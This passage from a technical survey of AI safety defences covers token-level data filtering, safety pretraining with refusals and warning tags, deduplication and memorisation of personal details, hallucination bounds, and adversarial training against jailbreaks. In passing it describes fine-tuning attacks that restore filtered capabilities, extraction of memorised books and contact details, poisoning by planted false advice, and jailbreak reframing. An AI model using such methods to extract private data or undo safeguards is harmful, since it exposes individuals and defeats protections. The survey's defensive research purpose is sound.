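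The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences currently available for published models, which is fair as a comparison with the alternatives. The framework also notes that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities, and that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its input.

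### Filtering token by token

Deleting whole documents discards useful text, such as the rest of an article about indoor farming that mentions *E. coli* in one sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted tokens. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine.

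Training a token filter requires labelled tokens, which hardly exist. The researchers created them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of separate features. They picked out 600 features that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that takes much less compute to run. It uses the context on both sides of a token, because the surrounding words determine whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term.

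The developer can treat the flagged tokens in two ways. Loss masking keeps them as context but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal masks the loss and also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, which makes the text choppier but prevents the model from learning anything from the removed words.

Both methods beat document filtering. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology. To express the effect on medicine, Rathi and Radford calculated an effective compute slowdown:

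slowdown = C / C₀(L)

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, L is that model's loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold.

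The 7,000-fold ratio probably relies on extending the trend line below the smallest model, because the models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in training computation and the ratio spans nearly four. It also does not mean that an attacker must spend 7,000 times as much to restore the missing ability. But other tests confirm that the effect is large. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and, when asked open questions, made false claims, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

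The advantage against fine-tuning was far smaller than 7,000. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after token removal as after RMU, an unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU. In their replication, Glarou and Jaggi found a narrower gap between token removal and document filtering, with an attacker needing about twice as many tokens to undo token removal.

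Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. When they flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, but this also removes more of the text that the model needs for other tasks.

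### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

Harmful text also contains information that a developer may want to keep, such as the history of lynching, which a model needs to know about to teach that part of American history. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore converted much of the harmful text into other forms. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated each document according to its score.

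A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to add context, and this rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens. In one example, the caption of a 1920 postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a user's harmful request and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues into what they call "moral education" articles, which explain why the behaviour is wrong.

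The researchers compared these measures on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Every model also received ordinary safety training, and nearly all then refused harmful requests. Differences between the measures appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, a harmless task that often weakens refusals.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning on mathematics |
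|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Deleting the harmful text without replacing it made the model less safe than not filtering. Adding rewritten text, then refusals, then moral education improved safety at each step. However, the researchers tested these additions only in that order, so the table does not show how well refusals would have worked without the rewritten text, or moral education without the refusals.

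The last row depends on a change to decoding. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a warning token at random positions in harmful passages, but never in safe ones. The inserted tokens amounted to 5% of the text's length. The model learned to predict the token near harmful content, and a decoding method called SafeBeam uses those predictions. It modifies beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends each with likely next tokens. For every extended answer, SafeBeam computes the probability that the warning token would come next, without needing to generate it. It discards the half of the answers for which that probability is highest, then keeps the most likely of the remaining answers.

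The model has to learn the association early. When the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the model still answered about 30% of the harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% when the tag had been present since pretraining.

### When to start

Maini's group applied its measures from the first token of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether that is the best time to start. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training. Each model trained only on safe text until that point, so the 100% model received only safe text throughout.

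With ordinary decoding, which draws each token from the ten most probable, the base models (those without post-training) that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. The study had no model trained on raw web text, so this result alone cannot show whether safe-only data is worse than no filtering, but it is consistent with the 43.8% that Maini and colleagues measured.

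SafeBeam, by contrast, worked best on base models that had trained with tags from the beginning, presumably because they had longer to learn what the tag goes with. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting the tags at 0% of training was again best for SafeBeam, while starting at about 20% was best for ordinary decoding. But when the researchers used an automated search for jailbreaks, SafeBeam did better with the models that started at 20% or 60%, and timing made no noticeable difference to ordinary decoding.

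Starting early did not reduce the models' general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that started at 0% had the highest. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start also means more rewritten text and more refusals in total, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, but they point out that more of this material did not consistently produce a safer model. A developer can reasonably conclude that they should choose the decoding method before the starting point.

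*Deep Ignorance* filtered out a narrow scientific subject, while the filter for Sam and colleagues' safe-only model removed anything harmful in tone or content. Sam and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but this difference may explain why the *Deep Ignorance* filter worked and theirs backfired.

### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering suppresses precise knowledge but not propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse or comply with harmful requests. A laboratory technique appears in few documents and a model cannot easily infer it from the rest, whereas rudeness requires no particular facts and a model can learn it almost anywhere. On this view, a model may even need some exposure to harmful text to avoid producing it.

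*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on how toxic training data affects a model. The researchers trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. Base models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. But when the researchers shifted the models' activations away from toxicity at query time, models trained with some 4chan text became less toxic than the model trained on clean text alone. Beyond a certain proportion of 4chan text, toxicity rose again.

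Their explanation is geometric. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is separate from all others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them. In a toy network, the entanglement of a rare concept fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction probably overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from it damages them as well. The theory fits the larger experiment, in which simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of the model trained with 4chan text.

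O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on text filtered for toxicity and harm. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they come from a single pair of small models.

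Refusal is also a propensity, and Rathi and Radford found an effect on it that the hypothesis does not predict. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal, which had almost no medical knowledge, refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

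Not every kind of filtering had this benefit. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The same problem could affect the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, which also deletes whole documents, but its models never went through the post-training that would have exposed it.

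Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model did not need to understand medicine to refuse, because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, models trained on filtered data struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, since both were equally unfamiliar. Abuse lacks this cue because it mostly consists of common words arranged in hostile ways, and a model trained on clean text will have seen nearly all of them. The two sets of results may therefore differ because technical knowledge usually has its own vocabulary and toxicity usually does not, but nobody has tested this directly.

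The hypothesis also seems too broad if it covers data from every phase of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined whether text about AI makes models more or less likely to misbehave. Most of the improvement came from adding stories of well-behaved AI, and also filtering out the existing discussion of AI helped only marginally more, which is consistent with the hypothesis. In post-training, however, a few examples can shift a model's behaviour, and removing the right ones helps. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) took 1,000 conversations that had already passed content moderation and removed those it predicted would cause misbehaviour. On a multiple-choice test of 15 kinds of misbehaviour, this gave the best result, or tied for it, in all four models tested. Deleting half of the conversations at random gave the worst result in three of them, so the benefit came from choosing what to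 delete and not from training on less data.

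## Data stage: removing duplicates, personal details and errors

A filter for dangerous biology or abuse does not remove a patient's phone number, because it screens only for harmful subjects. Whether a model later repeats the number depends heavily on how often it appeared in the training data. Developers therefore also remove duplicate text and personal details. Both steps reduce privacy leakage. They do much less to reduce hallucination, which would persist even if every sentence in the training data were true.

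### Why models memorise repeated text

Each copy of a passage in the training data produces another gradient update that makes the same words more probable. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that the rate at which models reproduce a passage rises much faster than the number of copies. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character strings from the training data appeared in it. Strings that occurred ten times in the data appeared about 1,000 times as often as strings that occurred once.

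Kandpal and colleagues do not explain the steepness, but simple arithmetic probably accounts for part of it. The probability that a model generates a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a modest increase in each token's probability can make the whole passage much more likely. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of about 0.5%. Raising each token's probability to 0.99 raises the passage's to about 60%.

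Training on the whole dataset more than once has a similar effect. In the smallest model, doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the amount of training text it reproduced, for strings with and without duplicates.

### Finding exact and near duplicates

C4, a widely used collection of web text, has about 360 million documents, so checking every pair for duplicates would take some 65 quadrillion comparisons. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) built two faster methods in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

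The first method finds exact repeats. It joins all the documents into one long sequence and alphabetically sorts every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end. For "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same text end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do, so a single pass down the list finds every repeat. When two documents shared at least 50 tokens in a row, the researchers deleted that stretch from one of them.

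Exact matching misses pages that come from a template, such as two flight adverts that differ only in their cities and months. For these, Lee and colleagues broke each document into all its runs of five tokens and looked for pairs of documents with a high Jaccard index, the share of runs that the two have in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A technique called MinHash avoids calculating this for every pair. It turns the runs into numbers and keeps a small selection of them as the document's signature, in such a way that similar documents tend to have matching signatures. Lee and colleagues divided each signature into 450 groups of 20 numbers and examined a pair further only if at least one whole group matched. The probability of that is

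P = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that the software selects a pair of documents for comparison is 0.04% when they share half of their runs, 30% when they share 70%, and 99.5% when they share 80%. It therefore skips almost all unrelated pairs and selects almost all close ones. It then compares the selected pairs token by token, and counts two documents as duplicates if turning one into the other means changing less than a fifth of the longer document.

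### What deduplication does to copying

Exact matching removed about 7% of the tokens in C4, including most copies of one sentence about wedding design that appeared more than 60,000 times. Near-duplicate matching removed about 3% of the documents. Lee and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. The figure was 0.19% after near-duplicate removal and 0.14% after exact removal. The models trained on less text were no worse at predicting new text.

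Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the same models with a different measure and found that deduplication reduced the amount of copied training text about 20-fold. Deduplication also made two of the three membership inference methods they tried much less accurate, but the third, which compares the model's predictions with those of a second model, worked almost as well as before.

No method catches every duplicate. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) attributes this partly to scale, since a method must be fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes of text, and partly to there being several reasonable definitions of a duplicate. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) adds that removing exact copies does not stop models from reproducing training data in slightly different words. Deduplication also leaves in any password or medical record that appears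 only once, so Lee and colleagues warn against relying on it to remove private data.

### Measuring memorisation

These early studies counted every copied passage as memorised, but a model can also reproduce a passage because the text is predictable. To measure the difference, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued correctly.

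In a test of only the next ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on. It also matched about 1.84% of the newer passages, which it could not have memorised, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. Over 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and just one of the 5,000 newer ones, and that one contained older text. Long matches are therefore much stronger evidence of memorisation than short ones.

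Checking only whether the model's most probable continuation is correct can miss memorisation, because a model can store a passage and still favour another continuation. Cooper and colleagues therefore also compared the exact probabilities the model gave to old and new passages. With this method, they found memorisation in 2.64% of the 50-token continuations, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

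They applied the same idea to Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, using four books from its training data. They set each book's threshold using a later book by the same author. On this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but essentially none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

Memorised text is often impossible to extract in practice. One passage from *The Da Vinci Code* that only just passed the memorisation test had a probability of around 10⁻²¹ of being generated. At a thousand attempts per second, generating it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could recover 12.3% of the book word for word.

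Commercial models also reproduce long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four of them on the first Harry Potter book. The longest nearly exact passage each model reproduced ranged from 821 words for GPT-4.1 to 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four models now have successors.

Famous books are an extreme case because other pages quote them so often. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) collects earlier estimates of memorisation across training data as a whole, which range from 0.1% to 10% of sequences, depending on the model, the data and the extraction method. Because memorisation is so uneven, such averages are little reassurance to any one patient.

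### Finding and removing personal details

Some developers search training data for personal details and delete them or replace them with placeholders. Trained models that recognise such details are too slow for pretraining data, so most of these developers rely on patterns, such as ten digits in the format of a US phone number. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, improved on earlier patterns by adding rules that discard lookalikes, such as numbers with an area code that does not exist. They ran their detectors on the Pile, a public training dataset, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

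This gave the researchers 483 genuine details. They then prompted Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on the Pile in 2023, with up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each detail.

| Type of detail | Detections in the Pile | Estimated share that were genuine | Genuine details that the model completed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 77% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 57% | 14.2% |
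| US phone numbers | 1.3 million | 22% | 3.3% |
| US phone numbers with country code | 0.2 million | 17% | 4.9% |

Across all types, the model completed 13.6% of the details exactly. Most of the strings detected as phone numbers were something else, such as the computing constant 2147483647, which begins with a Dallas area code. These false alarms do little harm, since they only remove some numbers from the training data. Missed details matter more, but Subramani and colleagues did not measure them, because people would have had to read huge amounts of private text to find them. Patterns for numbers and email addresses also don't detect names or diagnoses.

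Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, dispute that a model must have memorised an email address or phone number to complete it correctly. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In most of these cases the prompt nearly gave the answer away. For example, it contained the owner's name, which was also the first part of the email address, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit. When the researchers counted only prompts that had little overlap with the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero.

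Subramani and colleagues had no such control, so their 13.6% probably overstates memorisation. The stricter test used by Luo and colleagues can understate it, because it excludes memorised addresses when the prompt includes the owner's name. Comparing the results with addresses that first appeared after training, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia, would help separate the two explanations.

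Whether a model memorised an email address or guessed it makes little difference to its owner, but it matters to the developer because scrubbing the training data cannot prevent guesses. A model can still work out that Jane Smith's address at a company is probably jane.smith followed by the company's domain, or invent a phone number when queried.

People can remain recognisable even after every name and number is removed. A clinic's note about a small town's only vet, who lost a leg in a farming accident, would identify the vet to any neighbour who read it. Pattern-matching filters don't catch such descriptions, and if the clinic deleted everything a neighbour might recognise, it would have little left to train a model on.

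It is less clear how easily an attacker could exploit this kind of context. In tests by Ronaghi and colleagues, facts that an acquaintance might know were not enough to recover a diagnosis, but the details on an appointment reminder led the model to reproduce whole passages. The clinic has good reason to scrub the notes, because doing so would remove the link between those details and the passages. Scrubbing would not help if the model produced the vet's note in answer to an unrelated question.

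### Current practice in one open-weight model

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company prepared the data for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages. It calculated a short fingerprint of each page's text and kept one page for each fingerprint, which left 97 billion. It then used MinHash to find likely near-duplicates and confirmed most of them with a token-by-token comparison. This second round cut the English and technical web text from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion.

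That is far more than Lee and colleagues removed from C4, mainly because C4's creators had already done some deduplication. Reflection compares whole documents, so a paragraph repeated across many otherwise different pages could survive. The company accepted some false matches to keep the process fast. It also scrubbed sensitive personal details from all the pretraining data, but it doesn't report an error rate for this step.

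Reflection then deliberately repeated the text it considered most valuable. Further filtering had left 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and the model trained on 23.8 trillion, an average of 1.7 passes per token overall and 2.3 for code. If the pattern that Kandpal and colleagues found in a small model holds for a large one, this repetition undoes part of the privacy benefit of removing duplicates. But one or two extra passes add far less repetition than thousands of copies of a page.

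### Why clean data does not end hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model would still produce false statements after pretraining even if the developer had also removed every false sentence from the training data. The proof starts from the premise that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one, because generating text implicitly involves distinguishing valid statements from invalid ones.

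They turn this into a test. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half of false statements picked at random. Any language model can take the test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that

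generation error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof covers both ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts many false statements also generates them often. If it rejects many true statements, much of the training distribution lies below the threshold. A well-calibrated model generates statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in that distribution. Each of these statements has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of the below-threshold statements it generates must be false.

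The term δ measures how far the model departs from this kind of calibration, as the gap between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training distribution and how often the model generates them. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the gap were large, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would lower the loss, and training would normally have made that change already.

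Models rarely produce false statements that are easy to recognise, such as misspelt ones. Birthdays are different because they follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help anyone guess the next person's. For each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

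error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With a billion examples, the second and third terms together take off only about one percentage point, leaving nearly 19% before the calibration term. With a million examples, they take off more than 12 points, so the bound is much weaker for small datasets.

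The singleton rate matters because it indicates how much is missing from the data. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will probably be of species not yet in the notebook. Similarly, a training set in which many birthdays appear once probably omits many others. The unavoidable errors are therefore about facts that never appeared. The model may well have memorised some of the facts that appeared once, which improves accuracy but harms privacy.

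The bound assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that the questions people ask resemble those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues admit that this last assumption is unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it fails. Their assumption that the training data contains no errors is also unrealistic, and dropping it should likewise add errors, because models also reproduce the mistakes and conspiracy theories in that data.

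Calibration is the only one of the proof's assumptions that a developer can avoid. A system that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in the proof's sense. Post-training can make a model behave more like this system, although most benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### Repetition as a remedy

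If models hallucinate more when more of their training facts appear only once, deduplication might make hallucination worse by reducing facts with several copies to one. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested on small models whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear once. In a very simple model that predicts each item in a film's record from the one before, hallucination rose from about 0% to 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. Hallucination stayed below the singleton rate because calibration also got worse.

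They then fine-tuned larger models on 10,000 invented biographies. Repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40% in T5-Small, an older model. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it produces them more often and guesses less. Accuracy on direct questions held steady with the repetition but kept improving slowly without it.

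The 40% figure is a poor guide to current chatbots. GPT-2, which is closer to them in design, improved by only 8–10%, and only if the repetition came at the start of training. Repetition late in training made it hallucinate more. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may keep producing the facts that appeared most often in its training data.

Even so, the result shows a real conflict, because repetition in training data helps a model recall facts reliably but also makes private records easier to extract. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies a similar conflict with differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single record on the model. The clinic can avoid much of the problem by repeating drug guidelines and removing duplicates from patient notes.

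### Planted errors

Some errors in training data are deliberate. An attacker can increase the influence of false medical advice by posting it on many websites, but deduplication removes most of that advantage if the copies are similar. Deduplication may also remove an altered copy of a genuine guideline in which someone has changed one dose. The two versions would count as near-duplicates, and Reflection's pipeline, for example, would keep the one from the source it ranks higher.

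A web page that makes false claims in original wording passes both of these checks. To exclude it, the developer has to compare its claims with a trusted reference or accept text only from known sources. Either method is practical for a clinic's own documents but not for billions of web pages. Removing personal details does not help, since the page may contain none.

These checks address only one form of adversarial fragility, poisoned data. Jailbreaks and prompt injections work even when nobody has tampered with the training data. The checks also do little to prevent unsafe output, because a model can write new abuse or dangerous instructions without copying a passage or naming a real person.

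## Training stage: adversarial training and differential privacy

Developers can use adversarial training to defend against images altered to fool a classifier, which cleaning the training data does not prevent. They can use differential privacy to protect patient records that appear only once, which deduplication leaves in the data. Both methods change how the model learns and can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, but only differential privacy comes with a proof that also covers future attacks.

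### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a clinic uses a very simple classifier to screen photographs of moles. Each photograph has 100 × 100 grey pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x

Suppose a linear classifier gives a photograph of a mole a score of +0.5, where a positive score means that the mole looks suspicious. The photograph has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens the rest by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.5, and the classifier rates the mole as harmless. Nobody would notice a change of 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

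Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. The attack works because every change moves the score in the same direction.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that an attacker who can change each of n pixels by ε can move a linear classifier's score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. Larger images are therefore easier to attack with the same change per pixel. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, such changes raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel changed by a quarter of the brightness range, which is clearly visible, but people could still read the digits.

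Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. When they trained a network on images altered this way, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or higher.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this kind of training as a single objective:

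min over θ of E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bracketed part is the attacker's search for the most damaging alteration δ. E is the average over the training images, and the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise this average worst-case loss.

Training software handles the two parts with one loop inside another. In the recipe that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) followed in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, no pixel may change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The inner loop starts from a random alteration within this limit and repeats one step ten times:

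δ ← clip(δ + (2/255) · sign(∂ℓ/∂δ))

Each step moves every pixel by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss, and clipping brings any pixel past the limit back to it. The outer loop then makes one ordinary gradient update to the parameters, using the altered images with their correct labels. This update changes the model, so the inner loop has to build new alterations for the next batch.

If training brought the true worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted alteration could fool the model on those images. But the inner loop finds only a strong alteration, and a stronger one may exist, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were all of similar height. They therefore conjectured that a model trained against this search would also resist any other attack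 that relies on the same gradients. The similar heights are decent evidence, but not proof, that the inner loop works well.

### The price of robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that running a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training step by about nine. Training their best model to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck", took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Under attack, it classified about 74% of the pictures correctly, compared with 46% for the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained seven years earlier.

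Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however much computation was used. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. In a small study, people also scored near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their labels. The remaining ten percentage points are therefore due more to a flaw in the test than to a weakness of the models.

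Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this cost for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench scores each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In July 2026 the most robust models on its three main image collections had these results:

| Image collection | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
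|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates the accuracy lost by making models robust, since the best ordinary models also have better architectures. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models with the same architecture, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The leading robust models are still far from secure. Attacks changed their answers for about a fifth of the images they had classified correctly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and two-fifths on CIFAR-100.

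All the models on the leaderboard date from 2024 or earlier. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports the best newer result. Stalder and colleagues added random noise to each image, then smoothed it with a filter that preserves sharp edges. They did this both during adversarial training and when querying the finished model, so the defence belongs to the training and inference stages. Their largest model reached 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 73.7% for the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, and took about 35% as much computation to train.

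It is doubtful whether that model is more robust. Its accuracy was 73.0% under a version of AutoAttack that accounts for the random noise. On unaltered images it scored 90.1%, compared with 93.7% for the older model. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that part of the gain against larger alterations comes from the filter making gradients harder for the attack to follow. The saving in computation is the more convincing result.

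### From pixels to prompts

The inner loop is harder with text because words can't be changed by small amounts. One solution is to have software write jailbreaks against the current model and then train the model to refuse them. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes this as one of the most effective defences against jailbreaks. But it takes a lot of computation, because the software has to search through combinations of words and repeat the search as the model changes.

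Continuous adversarial training, a version that uses less compute, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts each token. The inner loop makes small changes to these numbers, as it does to pixels, in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely, and the outer loop trains the model to refuse anyway. A related method, latent adversarial training, changes the activations deeper inside the model instead.

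The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real word, so nobody could type them, and it isn't obvious that training on them should help against real jailbreaks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* proves that it does in a simplified case, where stripped-down transformers solve regression problems and the attacker adds misleading material to the end of the input. Allowing larger changes to the embeddings during training lowered the upper limit on the model's error under attack. A chatbot is much more complicated, so the proof explains why the method could work but not how well it does.

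Some prompts are harder to defend against than others, and averaging over all prompts can hide the hardest ones. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) therefore give more weight to the examples where the attack is most successful. Their method, WARDEN, uses the least favourable weights it can find within a set distance of the original weights. This limit keeps a few extreme examples from dominating training.

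With images, it is also sensible to limit the attacker to changes of 8/255 per pixel, because most pictures altered that little remain recognisable. None of these methods can reproduce that limit for jailbreaks, since someone who recasts a dangerous request as a scene from a play may change every word and still be asking for the same thing. Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem would cover only the alterations that the developer had thought to include.

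### A limit on the influence of one record

Privacy is easier to define. A patient is safe from a model if the model would have turned out much the same without that patient's record. Differential privacy makes this exact. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

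P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, ε and δ have new meanings. The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

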